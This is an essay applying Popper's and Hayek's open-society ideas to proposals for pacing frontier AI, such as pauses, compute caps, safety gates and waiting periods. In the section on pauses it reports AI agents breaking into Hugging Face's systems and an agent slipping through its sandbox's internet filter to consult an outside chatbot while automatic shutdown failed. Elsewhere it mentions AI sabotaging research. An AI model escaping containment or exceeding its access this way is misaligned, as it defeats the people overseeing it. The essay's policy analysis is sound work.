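# Do open-society principles favor deliberately slowing AI progress?

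## What do open-society principles say about how a society should change?

An open society is one whose people can criticise and change its institutions and policies, and remove its rulers, without violence. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) popularised the term in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of liberal democracy. The economist Friedrich Hayek was making a related case against central planning in the same years. Both held that nobody, including rulers and experts, knows enough to plan a whole society successfully. People now appeal to this idea on both sides of the debate over whether governments and companies should deliberately slow progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

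A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable of its time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, and many proposals for slowing AI would cap it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, so that progress depends less and less on how fast human researchers work.

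### Fallibilism

Popper came to politics by way of the philosophy of science. A scientific law makes a universal claim: the conservation of energy, for instance, rules out every perpetual motion machine, past and future. No pile of agreeing observations can prove such a claim, yet one genuine counter-example refutes it. Popper concluded that science grows by elimination. Researchers guess at an answer, work out what the guess forbids, and go looking for exactly that. A theory that survives stays in use until someone finds a better one, and it never becomes certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the formula in which he later summed up the process:

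P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

A problem (P₁) prompts a tentative theory (TT). Attempts to eliminate its errors (EE) then raise new problems (P₂), so the process has no last step. The formula reflects fallibilism, the general view that any belief or policy may be wrong, so people gain knowledge by finding and correcting errors.

Popper granted that testing is messier in practice than in logic. One conflicting observation rarely settles anything, because the instrument or the observer may be at fault, and finding the source of the error usually takes repeated tests. A critic also cannot question everything at once, and has to hold some background assumptions fixed while testing one part.

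In politics, the same attitude means that citizens keep the right to criticise the government, and that a society drops bad policies much as scientists drop refuted theories. Popper never defined "open society" tightly, and Royer's *Open Society Unresolved* calls it a concept that people have always contested. The idea is clearer in contrast with a closed society, where custom is beyond question, rank is fixed and people defer to authority. Popper's 1945 introduction, quoted in Bailly's *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*, describes the passage from the closed society to one that "sets free the critical powers of man".

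Popper thought the move from a closed to an open society was painful because it brings rapid change and personal responsibility, which many people find hard to bear. He called this the "strain of civilization", and he read Plato's *Republic* as a design for escaping it by stopping political and social change. Classicists objected that he had mistranslated Plato and missed the irony, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* acknowledges that they exposed real errors. Even if he misread Plato, his reading shows that he feared a society that prevents change and treats anyone who questions its arrangements as an enemy.

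### Removing bad rulers

Popper argued that political philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule, and had answered with the best, the many or the workers. He thought the question misleading, since any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent, even one the people choose. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist* about the theory in his 1945 book, asked instead how a state can be set up so that its people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He wrote in *Der Spiegel* (1987) that there are only two forms of state, those where this is possible and those where it is not.

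This is a modest case for democracy, and it doesn't depend on majorities being wise. Popper pointed out that the Athenians themselves knew a popular vote could go badly wrong, and he defended voting only as the least bad procedure anyone had invented for dismissing a government. Even a kind and clever dictator would fail the test, because such a ruler would take away everyone else's responsibility and nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes peacefully.

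The procedure does depend on some conditions. Voters can judge a government, Popper thought, because they have lived through its time in power and felt the results, even if few of them could have devised its policies. So the results have to show before the vote, and voters have to know whose results they are. He pressed this last condition hard enough to oppose proportional representation, on the ground that coalition partners can always blame one another. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the two-party system of the United States, which he admired, often divides power between the parties and blurs responsibility just as much.)

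### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

Popper argued that policy should work by trial and error, as science does, in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and again in *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as an essay in 1944–45 and revised as a book in 1957). He contrasted utopian engineering, which remakes a whole society to fit a picture of the ideal one, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time to reduce a clear problem such as unemployment or disease. The piecemeal reformer says beforehand what a change should achieve, compares that with what happens, and adjusts.

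Popper warned against reforming a country through changes so large that no one can disentangle their causes and effects. The same problem can arise in a school district. Suppose that too many pupils miss the first lesson of the day. The district starts school half an hour later in two of its twenty schools and predicts that absences there will fall by a fifth. After a year they have fallen by a tenth, and the buses now run late for the sports clubs, which nobody had foreseen. The district changes the bus timetable, tries again, and only then decides about the other eighteen schools. If it had changed the hours, the curriculum, the exams and the school boundaries everywhere in the same autumn, and absences had then risen, no one could have told which change was to blame.

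Popper thought nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform. His piecemeal engineer accepts this and "knows, like Socrates, how little he knows". The larger the changes a planner attempts at once, "the greater are their unintended and largely unexpected repercussions". The planner then has to improvise, which Popper mocked as "unplanned planning". When people do not behave as the plan requires, the planner tries to remould them. That takes a great deal of power, and those who hold such power tend to silence the critics who could have told them what was going wrong.

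Small steps also limit the damage. Popper argued in chapter 9 that if a new kind of insurance or a reform of the courts fails, the harm is not very great and a readjustment is not very difficult. A writer for Econlib, an economics site, compares the method to the Porsche 911, which has looked much the same for fifty years while each generation has refined the last. Like Porsche's approach, the method depends on having time to make the next version and on no flaw in the current one being ruinous.

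In section 21 of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper allowed that a piecemeal reformer may take on something as large as a constitution. He distinguished piecemeal reform by its caution and readiness for surprises rather than simply by its size. This makes the distinction more sensible but harder to apply, and Popper himself had trouble with it. At the time, he took the early Soviet experiments for piecemeal planning, a judgment that looks very strange now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it partly to his sympathy then with the Russian revolution.

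*The Poverty of Historicism* also makes an argument that bears on any plan for the distant future. Nobody can predict the course of history as an astronomer predicts an eclipse, because history depends partly on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Popper aimed this argument at Marxists, but it also applies to claims that AI is bound to bring abundance by a certain date, or bound to bring ruin. It still allows conditional warnings about what will probably follow if people do a certain thing.

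### Hayek and the knowledge that planners lack

In section 24 of the same work, Popper also argued, as Hayek did, that a planner can easily centralise power but cannot centralise the knowledge needed to use it wisely, which is scattered across many minds.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the classic argument for leaving decisions to "the man on the spot". Hayek complained that economists treat running an economy as calculating the best use of resources, when nobody ever has all the information about resources and preferences that the calculation requires. Much of what matters is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty, or a manager's knowledge of an idle machine. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central board, because compiling them requires lumping unlike things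 together, which discards the details on which a decision may depend.

That person still needs to coordinate with everyone else, and Hayek relied on prices for this. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it, switch to substitutes or look for new supplies without knowing why the price went up. For Hayek, then, the dispute was over who should do the planning, one authority for everybody or many people who each plan for themselves and adjust to one another.

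Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. His case against central direction is strongest where the useful knowledge is local and fleeting, and weaker where it is technical and held mostly by a few specialists. Applying this argument to AI requires deciding which kind of knowledge matters more. Engineers who test a frontier model may know about dangers that no user could discover, while a nurse or a bookkeeper knows better than any engineer what the model is good for at work.

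Popper drew on Hayek's work when he wrote against central planning, but he did not share all of Hayek's politics. He wrote that the injustice of the unrestrained capitalism Marx described "cannot be questioned", that the principle of non-intervention had to go, and that the state should build institutions to protect the economically weak from the economically strong. He also supported a minimum income for every citizen. Followers of Hayek tend to think that such social engineering usually backfires and enlarges the state. The political theorist Jeremy Shearmur has argued that the logic of Popper's own ideas should have made him warier of it. Popper did become somewhat warier in later editions of the 1945 book, where he preferred changes to the legal framework over direct action by officials because he thought direct action always adds to the power of the state.

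The open-society tradition has no general rule against governments interfering with an industry. A Popperian can support regulation if it goes step by step and citizens can see what it does and reverse it. A Hayekian will ask at every step how the regulators could know enough.

### Two readings for AI

One reading of these principles is that a society should protect the time it needs to correct mistakes. Piecemeal reform works because people can see the result of one step before they take the next. If new frontier models arrive faster than people can notice what the last ones did, trace the causes, argue about them and act, the changes pile up, and society is in the same position as the school district that changed everything in one autumn. Recursive self-improvement would make this worse, because the steps would come faster but people would not get faster at judging them. Afisi (2020), in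 *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, offers some support for this reading, interpreting Popper as favoring bold theories but cautious action and slow reform.

Popper was attacking plans that an authority imposes on a society. Nobody planned the spread of AI as a whole, and it results from the separate decisions of many firms and their customers, so calling it utopian engineering stretches the term. His argument about tangled causes still applies, because the difficulty of tracing effects to their causes depends on how much changes at once and hardly at all on who makes the changes.

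The other reading is that a society should protect the freedom to try things, because it can't learn by trial and error without trials. In chapter 9, Popper counted even opening a new shop as a small social experiment. Defenders of open-ended innovation, often called dynamists, combine this with Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered across society. A body that set the pace of AI for everyone would be making a single bet on behalf of the whole society without the knowledge needed to judge it, and it might never learn what the trials it prevented would have shown. It would also hold a good deal of power, so Popper's question about who can remove bad rulers would apply to it as much as to a government.

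This reading also has a gap. When a shop fails, it closes, and its owner bears most of the loss. Popper could welcome such experiments because the damage was small and easy to repair. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is also true of a frontier model.

Popper's ranking of political aims does not settle the matter either. He held that relieving misery comes before increasing happiness, which he called negative utilitarianism, and that no one may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. That is a reason not to accept grave risks to people now living for the sake of an abundant future. But Popper also listed disease and poverty among the evils to fight first, so if AI can help cure the sick, the same rule counts against a delay that leaves them untreated to make later generations safer.

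## What would deliberately slowing AI involve?

Proposals for slowing AI range from a worldwide cut in computing power to a two-week wait inside one company. Most proposals from 2026 use the term "pacing", which means choosing how fast frontier capabilities advance, without a full halt. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but left open when those tools should be used.

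Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, and that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

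Neither the letter nor the three steps settled what a company would have to do differently. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, and sorted the possible mechanisms into three types. An input limit caps the resources, chiefly compute, used to make AI more capable. A safety gate requires developers to meet a standard before continuing development or release. A speed limit caps how fast capability or scale may grow. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would combine all three in sequence.

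Pacing falls between two older ideas, the pause and the staged release. A pause halts some kind of development for a fixed time or until conditions are met. A staged release makes a system available to successively wider groups, with time to observe between steps, and does not restrict development.

| | What someone measures | What sets it off | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Whether training or capability research is still running | An accident, a date or an order | One company, or a government for all companies |
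| Input limit | The share or amount of compute going to capability research | A start date, after which the limit always applies | Companies, with auditors who check their records |
| Safety gate | Risk, judged from tests and a written argument | A plan to train or release a model of a certain capability | The developer, outside assessors, or an agency that can refuse |
| Speed limit | Time since a model finished training, or growth on a capability scale | Each new model that advances the frontier | The developer, or an agency that sets the limit |
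| Staged release | Misuse and faults among the current users | Each plan to widen access | Usually the developer alone |

### Pauses

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted frontier development twice in three months in 2026, Luo (2026) reported in the *Beijing News*. The first halt followed an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The second began after 20 September, when an agent working on a search task found a gap in the filter meant to keep its training environment off the internet and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its newest models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, with the models in offline environments,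 according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

That pause was a response to a known fault and could end once the fault was repaired. An industry-wide pause has no single fault to repair, so someone has to decide what would count as ready to resume. An open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month halt. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers, so any other use an auditor found would be a violation. A company could still cheat by training in a data centre that the auditors don't know about, or by collecting its customers' conversations during the ban to train on later. Lifland and colleagues regard the ban as a stopgap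 until the government has something better.

Even among people who want AI to slow down, few support a general pause. Leicht calls it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position. Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. Lifland disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), because he believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international agreement in the later essay.

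### Limits on compute

The most detailed proposal for limiting inputs comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the split after an independent auditor has verified it. The company would then move compute out of capability research. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

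Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress through recursive self-improvement, by a year. They doubt a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. They say they have low confidence in the details of the plan, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

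Developers could most obviously evade the cap by hiding compute or mislabelling its use. Auditors can look for hidden chips, but mislabelling is harder to catch because much research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also helps safety, and they concede that they have no crisp definition for edge cases. This strict rule also discourages some of the safety work that the slowdown is meant to make room for.

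The August proposal from the same group avoids the labelling problem. A company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and at least 25% on safety work, and publish nearly all the code and output from the safety share. If it used the safety share to get ahead, its rivals would get the results too. At most 5% would remain for private capability research. The government would adjust the two minimums based on a measure of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

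Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he warns that they are also easy to game. One attraction for people who dislike regulation is that the compute goes to customers. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might, for its own reasons, shift compute from research to serving users.

An older proposal would take compute away from everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later* that the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He offered this as a fallback in case making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a component that let them run only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. The approval would not name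 specific devices, so the signers would have to let every chip run or none, and no government could switch off only its enemies' chips. Manufacturers could evade the scheme by leaving the component out, and owners could evade it by disabling the component. The cut would also reduce the compute available to hospitals, banks and schools that use those chips, whereas Larsen and Dean's proposal would leave customers with more compute than before.

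### Safety gates

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or third parties they license would test the models. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. Under the last principle, pacing the frontier, an agency could block the training or use of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

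In September, Amodei also considered a cap on compute. Parekh (2026), who writes about technology for investors, explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows them down. Parekh also notes that the power to block training runs would be close to a licence to train.

A gate needs someone to judge risk, because no instrument measures it directly. In the usual design, the developer writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control, and outside assessors decide whether it is good enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this can work yet, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to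 be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and a company might win approval while carrying on as before. He adds that a gate takes effect only when a model is already close to dangerous, and by then a thief could have taken the research ideas behind it.

Lifland and colleagues think a gate of this kind would eventually be the best system, if people learn to run it well. Their example is a rule barring a company from running more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This limit is less strict than it looks, because a company that stayed at 1% every month for a year would face a total risk of about 11%.

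Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether assessors can already tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If they can, a gate holds back only the dangerous models, while a compute cap also blocks much harmless work. If they can't, the cap still slows AI progress, because it depends only on counting chips and classifying computing jobs.

### Speed limits

Amodei's proposed speed limit targets recursive self-improvement. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*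 (2026).

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this period is hopelessly short.

Waiting before using each new model for research causes delays that can add up. If a company trains five models in a row and would otherwise put each one to work on research the day it was finished, a 14-day wait delays it by at most 70 days in total, and probably far fewer, because its researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delays. If companies kept to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI would fully automate AI research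 about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the postponement happens once and research continues in the meantime.

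The AI Futures Project has proposed the longest wait. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Besides slowing progress, this would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own aims.

A waiting period is simple to state, but companies could get around it in several ways. A company could release a series of small improvements, each too slight to count as "significantly greater". Lifland describes his estimates as generous because they assume the wait applies to every such improvement. A company could also use unfinished versions of a model before the waiting period starts, or use a new model for safety research or product engineering and then apply the results to capability research. An evaluator inside the company might notice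 this, but an outsider almost certainly would not.

### Staged release

Developers have released models in stages since at least 2019, when OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in successively larger versions. Anthropic has now paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, improve. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

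A company that limits who can use a model learns about faults and misuse from a small group before a large group encounters them. This does not necessarily slow the frontier, because the company can keep a model from the public for months while its own researchers use it to build the next. That is why Amodei wants risk assessments to cover internal use. Limiting access also offers little protection after a theft, or once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can take back the copies. The gaps between stages of release have to be long enough for people to respond. Leicht gives the example of Mythos, a Claude model with strong hacking skills. People who defend computer networks may still be recovering from it when an equally capable model arrives that anyone can download.

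### What companies and governments had adopted by December 2026

Among AI companies, Anthropic has taken the most steps that outsiders can quantify. Besides the 14-day wait and the six-week delay, it agreed in October to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

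All of this is voluntary, and Anthropic has loosened its rules before. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a revised safety policy constrained the company much less than the old one had. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued.

OpenAI's two halts are over. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In November he told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model until they could make an extremely strong case that humans would stay in control, according to *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (EconoTimes, 2026). On the day of Amodei's second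 essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which calls for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they name no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called Amodei's September plan a step in the right direction, Luo reported. But the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement, Google DeepMind had credited it for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

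Governments have mostly relied on encouragement. Chief executives of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House has also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's five principles are still an outline. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the Congress that takes office in January 2027, and any bill will need the president's signature. As of early December 2026, companies still decided how fast frontier AI advanced in the United States.

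### How piecemeal is each proposal?

The list below ranks the proposals from most to least like Popper's piecemeal reform, based on how limited, observable and adjustable they are. It omits embedded evaluators and audited compute records because they don't slow AI by themselves, but most of the listed measures would be hard to observe without them. Measures higher on the list would generally gain less time.

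1. Anthropic's 14-day wait. It covers one company and one use of a model, evaluators can check it, and Anthropic can lengthen or drop it. Lifland has even published a forecast of its effect, although nobody will see how fast the same company would have moved without it.
2. Staged release. Each step is small and gives people something to observe. The developer can stop widening access at any point, as long as it still controls the weights.
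3. The six-week training delay. This is small and easy to extend, but it happens once, and Anthropic alone judges whether the time was well spent.
4. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. It would bind the whole industry through a single number. Amodei mentions an agency's power to raise that number, and a piecemeal version would need an equally easy way to lower it.
5. The 15% compute cap. Its percentages are the most observable quantity in any of the proposals, and a regulator could turn them up or down. Dropping from something like 64% to 15% across the industry in one month is a different matter, and it would upset so much at once that people would struggle to say which effects came from the cap. If companies began with disclosure and then lowered the share a few points at a time, the cap would belong near the top.
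6. Safety gates. They affect only models that seem dangerous, and an agency could revise the thresholds. But if no disaster followed, nobody could easily tell whether the gate had worked or the models had been harmless all along.
7. A general pause. Anyone can understand it and auditors could check it fairly well, but it stops every trial at the frontier together, and the people who impose it have to decide when to lift it with no new frontier models to learn from.
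8. Buterin's worldwide cut. The weekly signatures would make it surprisingly easy to reverse. In every other respect it is the furthest from Popper's method, because it would change nearly everything that depends on AI chips, everywhere, in the same week.

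## How could more time help a society find and correct its mistakes?

Every proposal for slowing AI would gain between a few days and several years. The open-society case for slowing is that people need time to find and repair mistakes, and frontier models may now be arriving too fast for that.

### The correction cycle

When a change goes wrong, people have to notice the effect, trace its cause, debate what to do, act, and check whether the action worked. Some steps in this correction cycle are hard to hurry. Asbestos workers fell ill decades after they breathed the dust, so no inspector could have found the cancers in the first year. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that society took decades to act on smoking even after people widely understood the harm. They propose a similar cycle for AI and warn that new problems may come up faster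 than institutions can respond. Some damage might also become permanent if nobody stops it early. Sudden job losses, for instance, could lead to unrest that is harder to repair than the original losses.

The argument for slowing AI progress is that if any belief may be wrong, any new model may do harm its makers did not expect. People learn about that harm by going through the cycle of finding and correcting mistakes. If another powerful model arrives before they finish, they have to tell the effects of the two models apart, and they may end up fixing one that hardly anyone still uses. A society whose cycle is longer than the interval between models therefore has a reason to lengthen the interval, so that people can finish more of each cycle. It has just as good a reason to shorten the cycle, which many opponents of a slowdown would prefer.

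In the newsletter essay *When Governance Falls Behind*, Lingenfelter (2026) compares a slow institution to a thermostat that reads the temperature once a week, which responds to heat but can't regulate a furnace. He argues that an institution can correct a system only if it can observe, act and observe the results before the system changes in ways that matter. He doesn't conclude that everyone should simply hurry, because the friction in hearings and court cases protects people from arbitrary decisions.

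More time makes correction possible, but people still have to take warnings seriously. Lingenfelter also gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and opposed the launch. NASA had had time to act on the problem, but it had come to treat each safe return as reassurance.

### An illustration with numbers

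In this invented example, developers release a new generation of frontier models every 4 months, and a correction cycle takes 12 months: 2 to notice an effect, 3 to trace its cause, 4 to debate it, 2 to act and 1 to check the result.

Suppose a new generation of AI models comes out every four months, starting with generation A. Generation B arrives while investigators are still tracing a problem that appeared with A, so they now have to work out which model is responsible. Generation C arrives in the middle of the debate about A, and many people in that debate argue from their experience of B. Generation D arrives a year after A, just as people find out whether the remedy for A worked.

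The general rule is a simple division:

generations per cycle = length of the cycle ÷ interval between generations

The same number gives the average number of cycles that are open at once, by a rule that queueing theorists call Little's law.

| Change | Months between generations | Months per cycle | Generations per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 14-day wait for each model | 4.5 | 12 | 2.7 |
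| 90-day wait for each model | 7 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Half the pace | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Half the cycle | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Half the pace and half the cycle | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |

At half the pace, B arrives after eight months, and by then investigators have finished tracing the effects of A. They can study one model at a time, but B still arrives during the debate. To remove the overlap completely, developers would have to release only one generation a year, a third of the original pace.

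The 14-day wait makes little difference, because B arrives after about four and a half months, before the tracing is finished. Both this figure and the one for the 90-day wait overstate the effect, since research with the previous model continues during the wait. Two weeks gives a company time to run more tests on a new model, but most of the cycle happens outside the company.

Halving the cycle gives the same ratio as halving the pace, but affects people differently. With a shorter cycle, they live with each fault for 6 months instead of 12, and useful new models arrive as quickly as before. A slower pace halves the number of new faults each year, but nobody fixes any of them sooner. Companies and governments could shorten the cycle by reporting incidents promptly, letting evaluators work inside the companies and preparing defences in advance. For example, Bernardi and colleagues mention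 that two American research agencies funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding security flaws had spread. On these numbers alone, shortening the cycle looks better. But four of the twelve months are for debate, and cutting them to a week would make a society less open.

The table also assumes that each cycle takes the same time however many are open, which is doubtful if the same few investigators, regulators and journalists handle them all. If they can complete only one correction a year and three new problems arrive each year at the original pace, the backlog grows by two a year. At half the pace, it grows by one every two years. With the 14-day wait, it grows almost as fast as at the original pace. A single long pause would clear some of the backlog, but it would build up again afterwards.

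Slowing could be less useful than the example suggests for two reasons. First, if a harm takes 20 years to show, 60 generations arrive in the meantime at the original pace and 30 at half that pace, and either way people get the next generation before they can learn from the last. The argument works best for harms that people could correct within months or a few years. Second, if D is much like A, a bank that learns to stop fraud with A can probably stop it with D too, so the overlap does little harm. But if D can do things that A couldn't, the lesson may be out of date when it arrives. The benefit of slowing therefore depends on how fast capabilities change, and the number of releases is only a rough guide to that. The example also leaves out what people can learn only by using a model. Researchers use formal models of learning to try to weigh this against the benefits of waiting.

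### Wiener on machines that act faster than people

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, disputed the common belief that people can always step in and change what a machine is doing because they built it. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they made, but the machine might have finished its task long before then, so "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

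Wiener's evidence was modest. Checkers programs of the time learned from their own games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat their programmers. He also thought that the designers of learning machines would lack a working understanding of how the machines reached many of their decisions.

Wiener compared controlling a machine to standing upright. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still fall over, because the body sends no information about its own position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know until too late that it is time to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with too many unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

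Wiener's argument is about how fast a machine operates, but the pacing proposals would change how fast new machines arrive. An agent that can break into a network in minutes will be just as quick if its developer waits a year to build it. Pacing helps only indirectly, by giving people more time to study a kind of machine before they start it. This fits Wiener's advice that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

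Amodei makes a similar case for using extra time to study AI, though he thinks that time has only recently become useful. He writes that AI models in 2023 were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, the value of a slowdown depends on its timing as well as its length.

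Wiener rejected "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better the result will be. He asked scientists to imagine where those powers might lead, but he did not propose slowing technology down.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious decades later, cities, jobs and daily habits depended on cars.

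Collingridge built on Popper's ideas. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge thought no one could justify a decision about a new technology in advance, and that better forecasting would not solve the problem. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover and undo quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they never depended on one.

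This advice has mixed implications for AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon, which makes a model far easier to correct than a motorway. Withdrawal gets harder once thousands of firms have built their work around the model, and impossible once anyone can download the weights. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge thought made large projects, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, hard to correct: long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. The data centres that train frontier models have at least the last three. Collingridge also thought that competition narrows the options, because rivals concentrate on the same approach and stop looking for alternatives.

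A slower pace would give society more time in which it can see some of AI's effects and still change course easily. Collingridge would also have cared about variety, so a limit that left two or three companies slowly building one kind of enormous model would follow only half of his advice.

Croy finds a weakness in Collingridge's theory. Making a technology easy to correct costs money and may delay its benefits. To decide how much correctability is worthwhile, people need some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, but Collingridge had said that nobody can know this early on. Croy argues that a completely ignorant society has no reason to prefer the cautious path over any other, and should probably try several. If it can predict some dangers fairly well, those dangers can justify going slowly. The case for slowing AI therefore cannot rest on ignorance alone. Its defenders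 have to say which mistakes they expect and why those mistakes would do more harm than waiting.

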